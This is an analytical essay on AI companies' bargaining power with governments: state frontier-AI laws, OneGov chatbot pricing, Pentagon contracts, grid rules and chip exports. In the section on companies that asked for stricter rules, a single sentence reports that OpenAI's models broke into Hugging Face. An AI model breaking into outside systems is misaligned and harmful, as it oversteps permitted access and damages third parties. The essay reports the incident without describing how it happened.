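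Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after getting the legislature to agree to changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* lists her among the governors who had served as a backstop for the industry.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
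| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Keep a safety plan; do not release models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

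Hochul cut the highest fines by 90 percent and dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but kept the 72-hour deadline. She also created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, while SB 53 created no such office. After she signed the bill, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it and called for a federal law.

The changes were a real gain for developers, but it is hard to connect them to the prediction that models would disappear from New York. Hochul had a simpler reason to copy California's SB 53. Developers would already have to comply with it, so a matching law would add little to their costs and be easier to defend against critics of a patchwork of state laws. She was also about to run for reelection, while Leading the Future was threatening to spend heavily against supporters of state AI laws.

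### OpenAI's promise to stay in California

In 2025 OpenAI needed California's attorney general not to block its plan to turn its business into a more conventional company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted the change partly to secure billions of dollars from investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charitable assets and could have gone to court to stop the plan.

In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California if the plan ran into too much resistance there. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. Leaving might have helped it little, because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would probably have kept his authority over charitable assets built up in the state.

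On October 28 Bonta announced that he would not oppose the restructuring. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the new company, which promised to remain in California and to put its safety mission first in decisions about safety and security. Altman wrote the same day that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

A company's promise to stay is valuable to a state even if the company has not threatened to leave. Reports that executives had discussed leaving may have made OpenAI's promise more valuable by making departure seem possible. But Delaware's attorney general also allowed the restructuring, on similar conditions, although OpenAI had no large workforce there to move. This suggests that the safeguards were the main reason the two officials agreed. Both sides made concessions, and OpenAI accepted limits on its new structure that it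 might have avoided with a stronger threat to leave.

### Illinois and "reverse federalism"

In spring 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety reports and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. This protection would have been worth far more to a developer than a longer reporting deadline, since one disaster could otherwise bankrupt it.

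Illinois enacted a different kind of law. *Regulating the Frontier*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, groups it with California's and New York's as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It therefore fits a plan that OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI wants states to adopt matching laws, which would give it much of the uniformity of a national rule without waiting for Congress to override state laws.

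The plan makes sense for a company that had failed to get preemption. PYMNTS, citing a September 2026 Politico investigation, reports that technology lobbyists had largely moved from trying to stop state laws to making them consistent. President Trump's order against state AI laws had scared legislators at first, but the Justice Department had not brought the lawsuits it threatened. Utah representative Doug Fiefia had dropped a broad AI safety bill under pressure from the industry and the White House. He planned to revive it after defeating a state senator backed by Leading the Future.

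*OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI was expanding its policy team as states did more to regulate AI. The company was less welcoming of states that wanted to exceed the common standard. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI warned that a Massachusetts bill would cause confusion. Legislators there wanted the strictest AI safeguards of any state.

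In California, OpenAI negotiated over a chatbot bill named for Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, thinks the resulting law could become a national model. OpenAI had strong reasons to bargain that were unrelated to moving its offices, since few legislators would have wanted to side with it against Raine's parents.

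Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI was promoting state laws while its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund campaigns for a federal law to override them. OpenAI had also asked for mandatory federal rules. Stan finds these positions consistent if the aim is to control "who holds the pen". But a company may also sincerely prefer one set of rules, whichever government writes it, because complying with fifty is expensive.

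### Companies that asked for stricter rules

Some requests went against the companies' apparent interests. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. A company in that position could expect tougher rules anyway, and could help choose them by proposing its own. Still, the request did not depend on a threat, and stricter duties would apply to OpenAI too.

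Anthropic supported the frontier laws in all three states, and critics have long accused it of using safety rules to hold back competitors. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said in October 2025 that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". According to PYMNTS, Anthropic answers that its proposals would not burden startups because they cover only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

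The revenue threshold is a good answer to the charge about startups, but it does not settle whether the rules favor Anthropic over other large developers. Anthropic already published a safety policy when SB 53 made such plans compulsory, so the law cost it less than it would cost a rival with no plan. Vipra and Korinek worried about this kind of advantage. But publishing a safety plan adds little to the costs of any company with $500 million in revenue, so the requirement would not hurt a rival much. Independent audits or licenses would be more expensive and deserve closer scrutiny for whether they favor some large developers over others.

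### How much the threats achieved

A government can depend on an AI company for taxes and jobs without depending on its models. California relies on developers for both more than New York or Illinois does, and could not replace either in the short run. It was still among the first states to regulate frontier models. In 2023, the EU could have turned to other American developers if OpenAI had left, but OpenAI could not have replaced the European market.

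Companies seldom explicitly made staying conditional on a concession. Altman came closest, and he withdrew his warning within two days. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 was a forecast, and unnamed sources revealed the 2025 relocation talks. When companies did withhold a product, as OpenAI did in Italy and Meta did with its image models, they were responding to data protection law. OpenAI made the concessions in Italy, and the most Meta could point to as a gain was a proposal that many other firms also wanted.

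The veto of SB 1047 is the best evidence that an exit threat works, because Newsom mentioned the industry's presence in California. But investors, startups and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had asked him to veto the bill, and few of them could have taken a frontier developer out of the state. If fear of departures had decided the veto, that fear should have been stronger a year later, when OpenAI and Anthropic were worth far more to California. Instead, Newsom signed SB 53, and neither company left.

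## Government contracts and national partnerships

A company that sells its model to a government can make officials depend on it. Few officials in California or the European Union depended on AI companies in this way during the disputes over safety rules. Some of the largest American deals of 2025 brought in almost no money, so the companies presumably hoped to gain something later.

### Chatbots for a dollar

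In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) began offering leading chatbots through a program called OneGov. OpenAI agreed to give any federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025). The government's earlier price was $191 per user a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 within a week. Later that month Google undercut both by offering Gemini for $0.47 per agency (GSA, 2025), and in September xAI offered Grok for $0.42.

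By September 2026, GSA estimated that its AI deals had saved the government about $1.4 billion and given roughly 3.5 million employees access to the tools. That is about $400 per employee, or roughly the old price of two ChatGPT subscriptions. Agencies are unlikely to have bought that many subscriptions at full price, so the estimate probably overstates both the government's savings and the revenue the companies gave up.

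Federal procurement rules warn officials about "buying-in", in which a supplier charges less than its costs to win a customer and expects to recover the loss later. The earlier bargaining example shows how this can work. Suppose a developer's model is worth 100 to an agency, a rival's is worth 90, and serving the agency costs the developer 10. If the developer and the agency split the gain equally, the price is 10, which only covers the developer's costs. If the developer gives the model away for a year, it loses 10. But by the end of that year, staff have built their routines around the model, and switching to the rival would cost the agency 30. The rival's model is now worth only 60 to the agency, so the developer can charge 25. Its second-year profit of 15 more than makes up for the first-year loss, although neither model has improved.

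Procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman thinks habit is a bigger obstacle to switching AI suppliers than technology. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, she says she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. She warned in March 2026 that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal", and advised them to secure terms while they could still walk away. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) similarly argues that businesses may stay with a cheap early supplier even after better alternatives appear.

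But several companies made nearly free offers at once, which should have weakened the effect. An agency could try ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a total of $2.47 and let different offices get used to different products. GSA officials said the offers were meant to allow such trials, because agencies wanted to test the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase.

### What happened at renewal

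The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deals were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A month earlier, agencies still had little public information about what they would pay after that. FedScoop found that a reseller's page for Gemini said only that customers would have to renew at a per-user price, and that the page for Claude gave no renewal terms.

OpenAI replaced the $1 price with usage-based charges at a 50% discount, from October 2026 through 2028. It also waived a monthly license fee of $15 per user and opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments (FedScoop, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic kept its old price for another month, then also began charging by use, at a 40% discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its $0.47 price twice, first to mid-November and then to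 February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

Agencies therefore had to start paying more than a token price for two of the three products, as Tillipman had expected. They paid less than the companies' standard prices, and neither company required a minimum purchase. But the discounts don't limit an agency's total bill, because the companies set the standard prices and staff may use the models more each year. Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that usage-based charges are hard to predict.

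If a year of use had left agencies unable to switch, Google could have raised its price too, and OpenAI would have had little reason to offer half off. Competition probably held prices down. The companies may also still care more about gaining users than profiting from them, in which case agencies' ability to switch won't really be tested until the companies seek a profit.

The Department of Health and Human Services shows how dependence on an AI company can develop. It gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. In October 2026, twelve days before its discount on Claude was due to end, it announced that it would award Anthropic a temporary contract without competition, saying that only Claude could meet its needs. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) reports that those needs included chat, drafting and summarizing, which any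 leading chatbot can do. Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence and doubted that avoiding the trouble of switching was a proper reason to skip competition.

The department did Anthropic a favor by awarding it a temporary contract without competition, and its stated reason was that it already used Claude. But the department had also shown that it could switch. After President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, it began moving a Food and Drug Administration chatbot from Claude to Gemini. It also plans to hold a competition for longer contracts. Replacing Claude seems to require only months and some inconvenience, so the department's dependence on it may have gained Anthropic little beyond the temporary contract.

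Companies also got better terms on how civilian agencies may use their models. GSA's March 2026 draft of its "any lawful" use clause would have given the government an irrevocable license, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A revised draft in June dropped that term, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The final clause became mandatory on October 19.

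Ordinary persuasion can explain much of this change. GSA held two rounds of public comment, and civil liberties groups, which had nothing to sell, also objected to parts of the draft. Will (2026) notes in *‘Hallelujah’* that the final definition of sensitive government data closely resembles a test Tillipman had proposed at a public session in July. Palantir, a software company and major government supplier, asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, but GSA did not. GSA had reason to fear losing suppliers, but it would have had the same reason with any clause that many suppliers disliked.

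### Rivals on the classified networks

The Defense Department capped each of its 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI at $200 million, but it could spend far less. When it announced OpenAI's award in June 2025, it committed just under $2 million.

Until February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems. On February 23 a defense official confirmed that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok on those systems for any lawful purpose, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* reports that officials admitted replacing Claude with Grok would be difficult because they considered Grok less advanced and less reliable. OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27, and Google confirmed one on April 28.

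| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | All lawful use |
| Surveillance of Americans | No deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased data | Model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | No limit made public |
| Autonomous weapons | Model may not direct them independently where law or department policy requires human control | Model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | No limit made public |
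| Technical control | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters | Google must help change its filters if the government asks | No terms made public |

OpenAI published parts of its contract and argued that they protected its principles better than Anthropic's original contract had protected Anthropic's. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so the government could not loosen the limits later by changing the rules. The published wording is less clear. It dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons only in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to what "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires and gives no date. President Trump ordered a revision of the weapons directive in June.

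Tillipman (2026) argues in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* that OpenAI's control of the cloud service and safety filters used to deliver its model could restrict the Pentagon more than the written limits Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon may have accepted a practical restriction from OpenAI that it would not accept from Anthropic as a contractual right.

Google kept less control in its Pentagon contract, which gives it no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticized the contract's limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The Next Web reported that more than 580 Google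 employees had signed a letter asking the company to refuse such a deal, and that Google confirmed the agreement a day later. After an internal ethics review, Google did drop out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms. It could refuse that project without losing the larger relationship, and the Pentagon could continue with other companies.

Each new agreement reduced what any one developer could demand, because the Pentagon needed only one good rival willing to accept its terms. By May, three companies had agreed to lawful use on classified networks. Tom's Hardware reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. OpenAI's position weakened too, since the Pentagon could turn to Google if OpenAI later refused a request.

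The NSA was partly an exception. The Pentagon had confirmed in March that OpenAI's agreement did not cover its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and that serving them would require a new contract. The NSA had neither the newest chips nor an agreement with OpenAI when it was negotiating to keep Anthropic's model that spring.

OpenAI also made requests that would help its competitors. It asked the Pentagon to offer all developers the same terms and try to settle the department's dispute with Anthropic, and it told officials that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. OpenAI had considerable leverage that week because the department had just broken with Anthropic, which supplied its main classified model, and officials doubted that Grok could replace that model. But there is no evidence that OpenAI made its own agreement conditional on these requests, and Hegseth signed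 the designation on March 3 anyway.

### SpaceX and the quarrel of 2025

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which acquired xAI in February 2026, is much harder for the government to replace than any AI developer has been so far. The strongest test of its leverage came in the summer of 2025, when Musk and President Trump fell out over a tax and spending bill.

On June 5, 2025, Trump suggested that the government could save billions of dollars by ending its subsidies and contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was then the only American vehicle carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's alternative, Starliner, had returned without its crew the previous September because of technical faults. Musk withdrew his threat within hours.

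The administration then reviewed SpaceX's contracts. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials concluded they could not cancel most of them, because the work was vital to the Defense Department and NASA. Two months before the quarrel, the Space Force had assigned SpaceX 28 of 54 planned national security launches, worth about $5.9 billion. Another company would have needed years to build and certify enough rockets to take over that work. The Pentagon, by contrast, replaced Claude in most of its classified work within about six months.

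SpaceX's position protected its existing business, but it did not stop the bill Musk was fighting, which Congress passed and Trump signed on July 4. The law ended a tax credit for buyers of electric cars, which had benefited Musk's car company, Tesla. Musk's threat to withdraw Dragon also gave the government a stronger reason to develop substitutes, which would reduce his leverage. The *Washington Post* reported that NASA and Pentagon officials had urged competing space companies to speed up their work.

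xAI received its Defense Department award on July 14, less than six weeks after the quarrel began. This could look like a benefit of Musk's importance in space, but three developers without rockets received awards with the same ceiling. The merger could make such cases harder to judge. Officials who could easily do without Grok might still hesitate to drop it if they feared a dispute over launches. No public record shows Musk or his executives connecting the two, and the Pentagon's desire for several AI suppliers is enough to explain why it wanted Grok.

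### Britain's agreements

In 2025 the United Kingdom made agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI while it was deciding whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission and whether to pass a law on the most powerful models. Both decisions mattered to all three companies.

| Date | Company agreement | Copyright or AI law |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | | The government says it will seek to legislate on the most powerful models |
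| December 2024 | | It proposes to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner objects |
| February 2025 | Anthropic signs a memorandum on using AI in public services | The copyright consultation closes 11 days later |
| June 2025 | | Parliament passes a data law without the copyright transparency duties that the House of Lords wanted |
| July 2025 | Google Cloud agrees to help train civil servants, and OpenAI signs a memorandum | |
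| December 2025 | Google DeepMind signs an agreement on science and public services | No bill on the most powerful models has appeared |
| March 2026 | | The government abandons its preference for the December 2024 copyright plan |

No public document makes any of these agreements conditional on either decision. The memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary and not legally binding. The OpenAI memorandum covers possible uses of AI in areas such as justice and education, possible investment in data centers, and sharing technical information with the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

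The order of events also gives little reason to think the agreements won developers a copyright favor. The government proposed the plan developers liked before it signed any of the memorandums, and stopped preferring that plan after it had signed them all. OpenAI had asked for even more freedom to train on copyrighted work than the plan offered. Ministers successfully resisted the transparency duties in June 2025, but they had opposed them throughout the debate, and musicians and authors were campaigning just as publicly for the duties.

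The delay to Britain's AI bill is harder to explain. Developers benefited from it, and the institute relied on their voluntary cooperation to test models before release. Ministers might have worried that a strict bill would make the companies less cooperative, although a law could also have made the testing compulsory. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. That would have given Britain a reason to wait even if no developer had offered it anything.

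The agreements did bring the companies close to ministers. The *Guardian* reported that Sam Altman and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had discussed giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, which could have cost £2 billion. The proposal was not adopted, but if it had been, millions of voters might have objected to any later minister who let the subscription lapse. Culpepper and Thelen found that popular platforms have this kind of protection.

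### OpenAI for Countries and California

OpenAI launched a wider program, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. It offered to help governments build data centers at home, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and raise money for startups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's data center project. OpenAI aimed for ten partners at first and said it would coordinate with the US government. The United Arab Emirates became an early partner through a data center agreement. In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British chancellor, to run the program.

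A partnership of this kind can create dependence on both sides. A country that adapts its schools or tax office to ChatGPT will find it harder to leave, and if the project's advanced chips need an American export license, it also depends on decisions in Washington. But a data center can't be moved, so once OpenAI or its investors have paid for one, the host government can threaten to raise its taxes or restrict its electricity. The country should therefore have more leverage after construction than before, when several countries may be competing for the same investment.

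California became a customer of one of the companies it regulates when it made an agreement with Anthropic in June 2026. In *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI*, Chakraborty (2026) describes the agreement as the latest step in Governor Gavin Newsom's effort to make the state a testing ground for AI in government. Newsom had signed SB 53 nine months earlier, with Anthropic's support, so any dependence the agreement created cannot have shaped that law. Such dependence could affect how firmly the state enforces the law or whether it adopts stricter rules. Newsom also had a political reason to choose Anthropic, since he was one of Trump's most prominent opponents and the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

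### Whether the sales brought other favors

The evidence that a government needed a company is strongest for SpaceX and weaker for Claude at the health department. Elsewhere officials had several suppliers, often by choice. Only Musk openly tied his company's service to a dispute with the government, and he backed down the same day. The companies won contracts, users and some better terms, but there is no sign that offering or withholding a model won them a change in the law.

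Governments would probably have made most of these deals without pressure. The Trump administration wanted its agencies to adopt AI quickly, and GSA presented the cheap chatbots as part of that policy. OpenAI had asked for simpler rules for pilot programs in March 2025, and OneGov gave agencies an easy way to run them, but competitors got the same opportunity within weeks. A critique in Tech Policy Press argued that the $1 deal was about power rather than price. That may eventually prove right, but in the first renewals the companies have mainly used their new position to start charging for their products.

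The next negotiation could be harder for the government. OpenAI's discount expires three weeks before a new president takes office in January 2029. By then, federal employees will have used ChatGPT under these deals for more than three years. Agencies will be better placed to negotiate if they already use another supplier's model regularly and can move their records and working methods to it.

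## Electricity, public money and chip exports

A frontier developer earns little from government contracts compared with what it spends on data centers. OpenAI's 2025 Defense Department award was worth up to $200 million, while OpenAI and its partners planned to invest more than $400 billion in American data centers over three years. A tax credit or an early grid connection for those sites could be worth far more than the award, and one export license can be worth billions of dollars to a chip maker. These favors can raise other people's electricity bills or strengthen a rival country, and the government sometimes demanded payment for them.

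### What OpenAI asked for and what it offered

In a public letter to the White House science office on October 27, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, about the output of 100 large nuclear reactors (Lehane, 2025). The United States added 51 gigawatts in 2024 and China added 429, a difference he called the "electron gap".

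Lehane also wanted Congress to widen a tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centers, servers and grid equipment such as transformers. The credit is worth 35% of a qualifying investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If half of the planned $400 billion had qualified, the credit would have been worth $70 billion to OpenAI and its partners.

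Lehane proposed grants, cost-sharing, loans and loan guarantees for companies that make transformers, cables, copper, aluminum and specialized steel. OpenAI would have benefited too, because data center builders often had to wait more than two years for critical equipment. Stigler expected industries to seek this kind of help for products that complement their own.

The letter's other main requests were for faster grid connections and shorter environmental reviews. Projects with simple, finished designs would get a fast track, and a data center could connect before the local grid was ready if its operator agreed to use less power during shortages. Agencies would also spend less time on reviews under the main laws on clean air, clean water and environmental impact.

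In return, OpenAI described what it was already doing. It had announced six American sites for Stargate, with nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity, and it promised to train workers, build some of its own power supply, and design data centers that could use less electricity at peak times. An analysis that OpenAI commissioned estimated that its five-year plans would need the equivalent of 20% of the country's existing workforce in skilled trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics. That would create many jobs, but also a shortage of electricians for everyone else.

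OpenAI had announced the $500 billion Stargate plan in January, and Lehane did not say that the company would build less, or build abroad, if the government refused. Most of the letter could have come from Amazon or Meta, because it relied on the kind of influence Lindblom described, in which officials want investment and companies decide where to put it.

One proposal did address one of the government's own needs. Lehane wrote that classified networks were running short of AI chips, and proposed a "Classified Stargate" of secure data centers that private investors would help fund. If officials had built such centers in time, the National Security Agency might not have depended on Anthropic's model in the spring of 2026.

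### The "backstop" remark

Nine days after the letter, at a *Wall Street Journal* conference, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee, which was not among the letter's requests. She said the guarantee "allows the financing to happen" and called it a "backstop" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*).

A loan guarantee can be a large subsidy even if the government never pays anything. Suppose lenders would charge a company 8% interest on a $100 billion loan. If the government promises to repay them if the company fails, they might accept 5%, which would save the company $3 billion a year. Taxpayers would risk owing up to $100 billion.

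Friar withdrew the remark the same evening. She wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that her choice of word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, ruled out any "federal bailout for AI", as ITPro reported. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. By November 7 unnamed officials were saying the idea was not on the table, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

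Altman's denial fits the October letter, which sought loan guarantees for suppliers but only a tax credit for data centers. It fits less well with OpenAI's March 2025 submission, which supported "Government offtake and guarantees" as a way to finance AI infrastructure. Under an offtake agreement, the government commits in advance to buying computing power. President Trump's July order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), also told the Commerce Department to support large projects financially and listed loan guarantees and offtake agreements among the possible methods. Friar's remark was therefore less of a departure than the reaction suggested, though she was talking about debts one company was taking on.

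Sacks said he refused because the country had several leading AI companies and others would replace any that failed, Storyboard18 reported. But a company's failure can be dangerous even when its customers can easily switch to a competitor. Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and a default could hurt its lenders, chip makers and cloud providers.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, suspected that OpenAI wanted this protection. In a letter to Sacks and the White House science office, she suggested that the company might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have "no choice but to step in with public funds", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025). Large commitments fit her theory, but they would fit equally well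 if the company expected demand to grow. Officials said no in November 2025, but they might find that much harder in a financial crisis.

### Faster connections, and who pays for them

OpenAI got more help with grid connections and permits than with money. Some of that help was under way before Lehane wrote his letter. The July order had directed agencies to speed up permits, and a few days before the letter, the Energy Department had asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write standard rules for connecting very large users. Lehane welcomed both efforts.

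FERC then approved several changes that resemble his requests. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two at the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. One aims to settle a large user's connection within 90 days. The other gives a large user interruptible service for up to seven years while utilities build the equipment for a full connection. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, won approval to fast-track up to ten large power plants a year.

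On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large electricity users or change them. The new rules would have to speed up connection studies and keep data centers' costs off other customers' bills. But the commission let each region write its own rules instead of imposing a national standard. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that it had stopped short of what the administration wanted. The operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

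The grid rules cover any industrial or commercial site above a size threshold, which FERC proposed to set at 50 megawatts. A steelworks or a bitcoin mine would benefit as much as OpenAI, so the rules are poor evidence that officials feared losing a particular AI model.

By then voters were blaming data centers for their electricity bills, and politicians of both parties wanted the companies to pay. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" with President Trump. They agreed to build, bring or buy the power their data centers need and to cover the cost of grid upgrades, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They also agreed to keep paying whether or not they use the electricity. Otherwise, if a data center closed early, a utility's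 other customers could have to pay for the power plant built to supply it. Anthropic, which the president had cut off from federal work days before, did not sign, but it had announced a similar commitment in February.

The pledge is voluntary. *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge* (Merino, 2026) reports that nearly 200 more parties joined it in July, including governors and utilities. Yet technology companies were reportedly resisting an attempt to write the promise into California law (Morales, 2026, *President Trump expands AI data center 'ratepayer protection pledge'*). A company may support a law's aim and object to its details, but a pledge still costs it less than a law if business turns bad, because nobody can fine it for breaking a pledge.

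Some utilities have binding contracts instead. Orrick describes agreements in which a data center developer puts up financial security, often covering ten years of expected energy costs, and owes a fee if it pulls out. FERC approved one between Amazon and the Pennsylvania utility PECO in November 2025. FERC Commissioner Judy Chang warned that deals negotiated one at a time may not protect other customers well enough.

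Congress tried to go a little further than the pledge. The Ratepayer Protection Act would require state regulators to consider making users of 100 megawatts or more pay the full cost of the upgrades they cause, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). The House passed it 417–3 in September, but a Senate vote to take it up failed 57–43 on September 30, short of the 60 votes needed. States could have considered the standard and rejected it, and the Democrats' Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" and demanded a binding requirement, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). His party takes control of Congress in January 2027, so the companies may end up facing a stricter law than the one that failed.

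Regulators did not always side with residential customers, however. PJM wanted to be able to cut off large users during shortages if they had not brought new generation to match their demand. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, which spared data centers a considerable risk (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The same month, the Energy Department urged PJM to track whether projects are delayed or canceled, so that it can charge the customers responsible for new power plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

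Lehane's requests for money made less progress. Thomson Reuters reported that in 2026 the chip industry was still campaigning to keep the existing tax credit from expiring and to extend it to chipmaking materials. There is no sign that Congress extended it to AI data centers. The White House's March 2026 list of energy policies does not include a target of 100 gigawatts a year. Lehane had also proposed a national reserve of raw materials, and in February 2026 Trump announced a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals. China's limits on exports of rare earths, which carmakers and weapons makers also need, are enough to explain that decision.

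This record fits Culpepper's theory. The companies made gains on the technical rules for connecting to the grid, but they had to promise to pay when the issue was electricity bills, which everybody gets.

### The three-tier rule and the Gulf

Chips are the other scarce input for a data center, and the US government decides which countries can buy the best ones. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits. Most other countries faced a cap on the total computing power they could import, and the bottom tier, which included China and Russia, could import almost none.

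In March 2025 OpenAI proposed keeping the Biden rule's tiers but changing which countries belonged in them. The top tier would include any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed little risk of passing chips on to China. Only countries that had failed to stop such smuggling would stay in the middle tier, and the bottom tier would stay closed. OpenAI also wanted to end the caps on computing power for top-tier countries. Because the Biden rule's caps fell on the middle tier, this would mainly have freed the countries that moved up. Their data centers could not have used Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's chips, or worked for China's military.

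This suited OpenAI, which wanted to sell its models and build data centers around the world without helping its Chinese competitors. But on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the whole rule. That gave OpenAI the looser treatment of friendly countries it wanted, but also removed the framework it had offered to keep. Officials could now negotiate with each country separately instead of applying published tiers, which let them bargain over every large sale.

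Trump was visiting the Gulf that week. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia had both been in the middle tier. The UAE and the United States agreed on a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the UAE promised to finance or build data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. OpenAI later announced that it would build one gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus with partners including Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, agreed to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

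The Commerce Department issued the licenses slowly. Press reports had described a plan to let the UAE import 500,000 top chips a year, but in November 2025 the department cleared G42 and Humain for the equivalent of up to 35,000 each. Releasing chips in small batches lets officials check whether any have gone missing and whether the promised investment has arrived.

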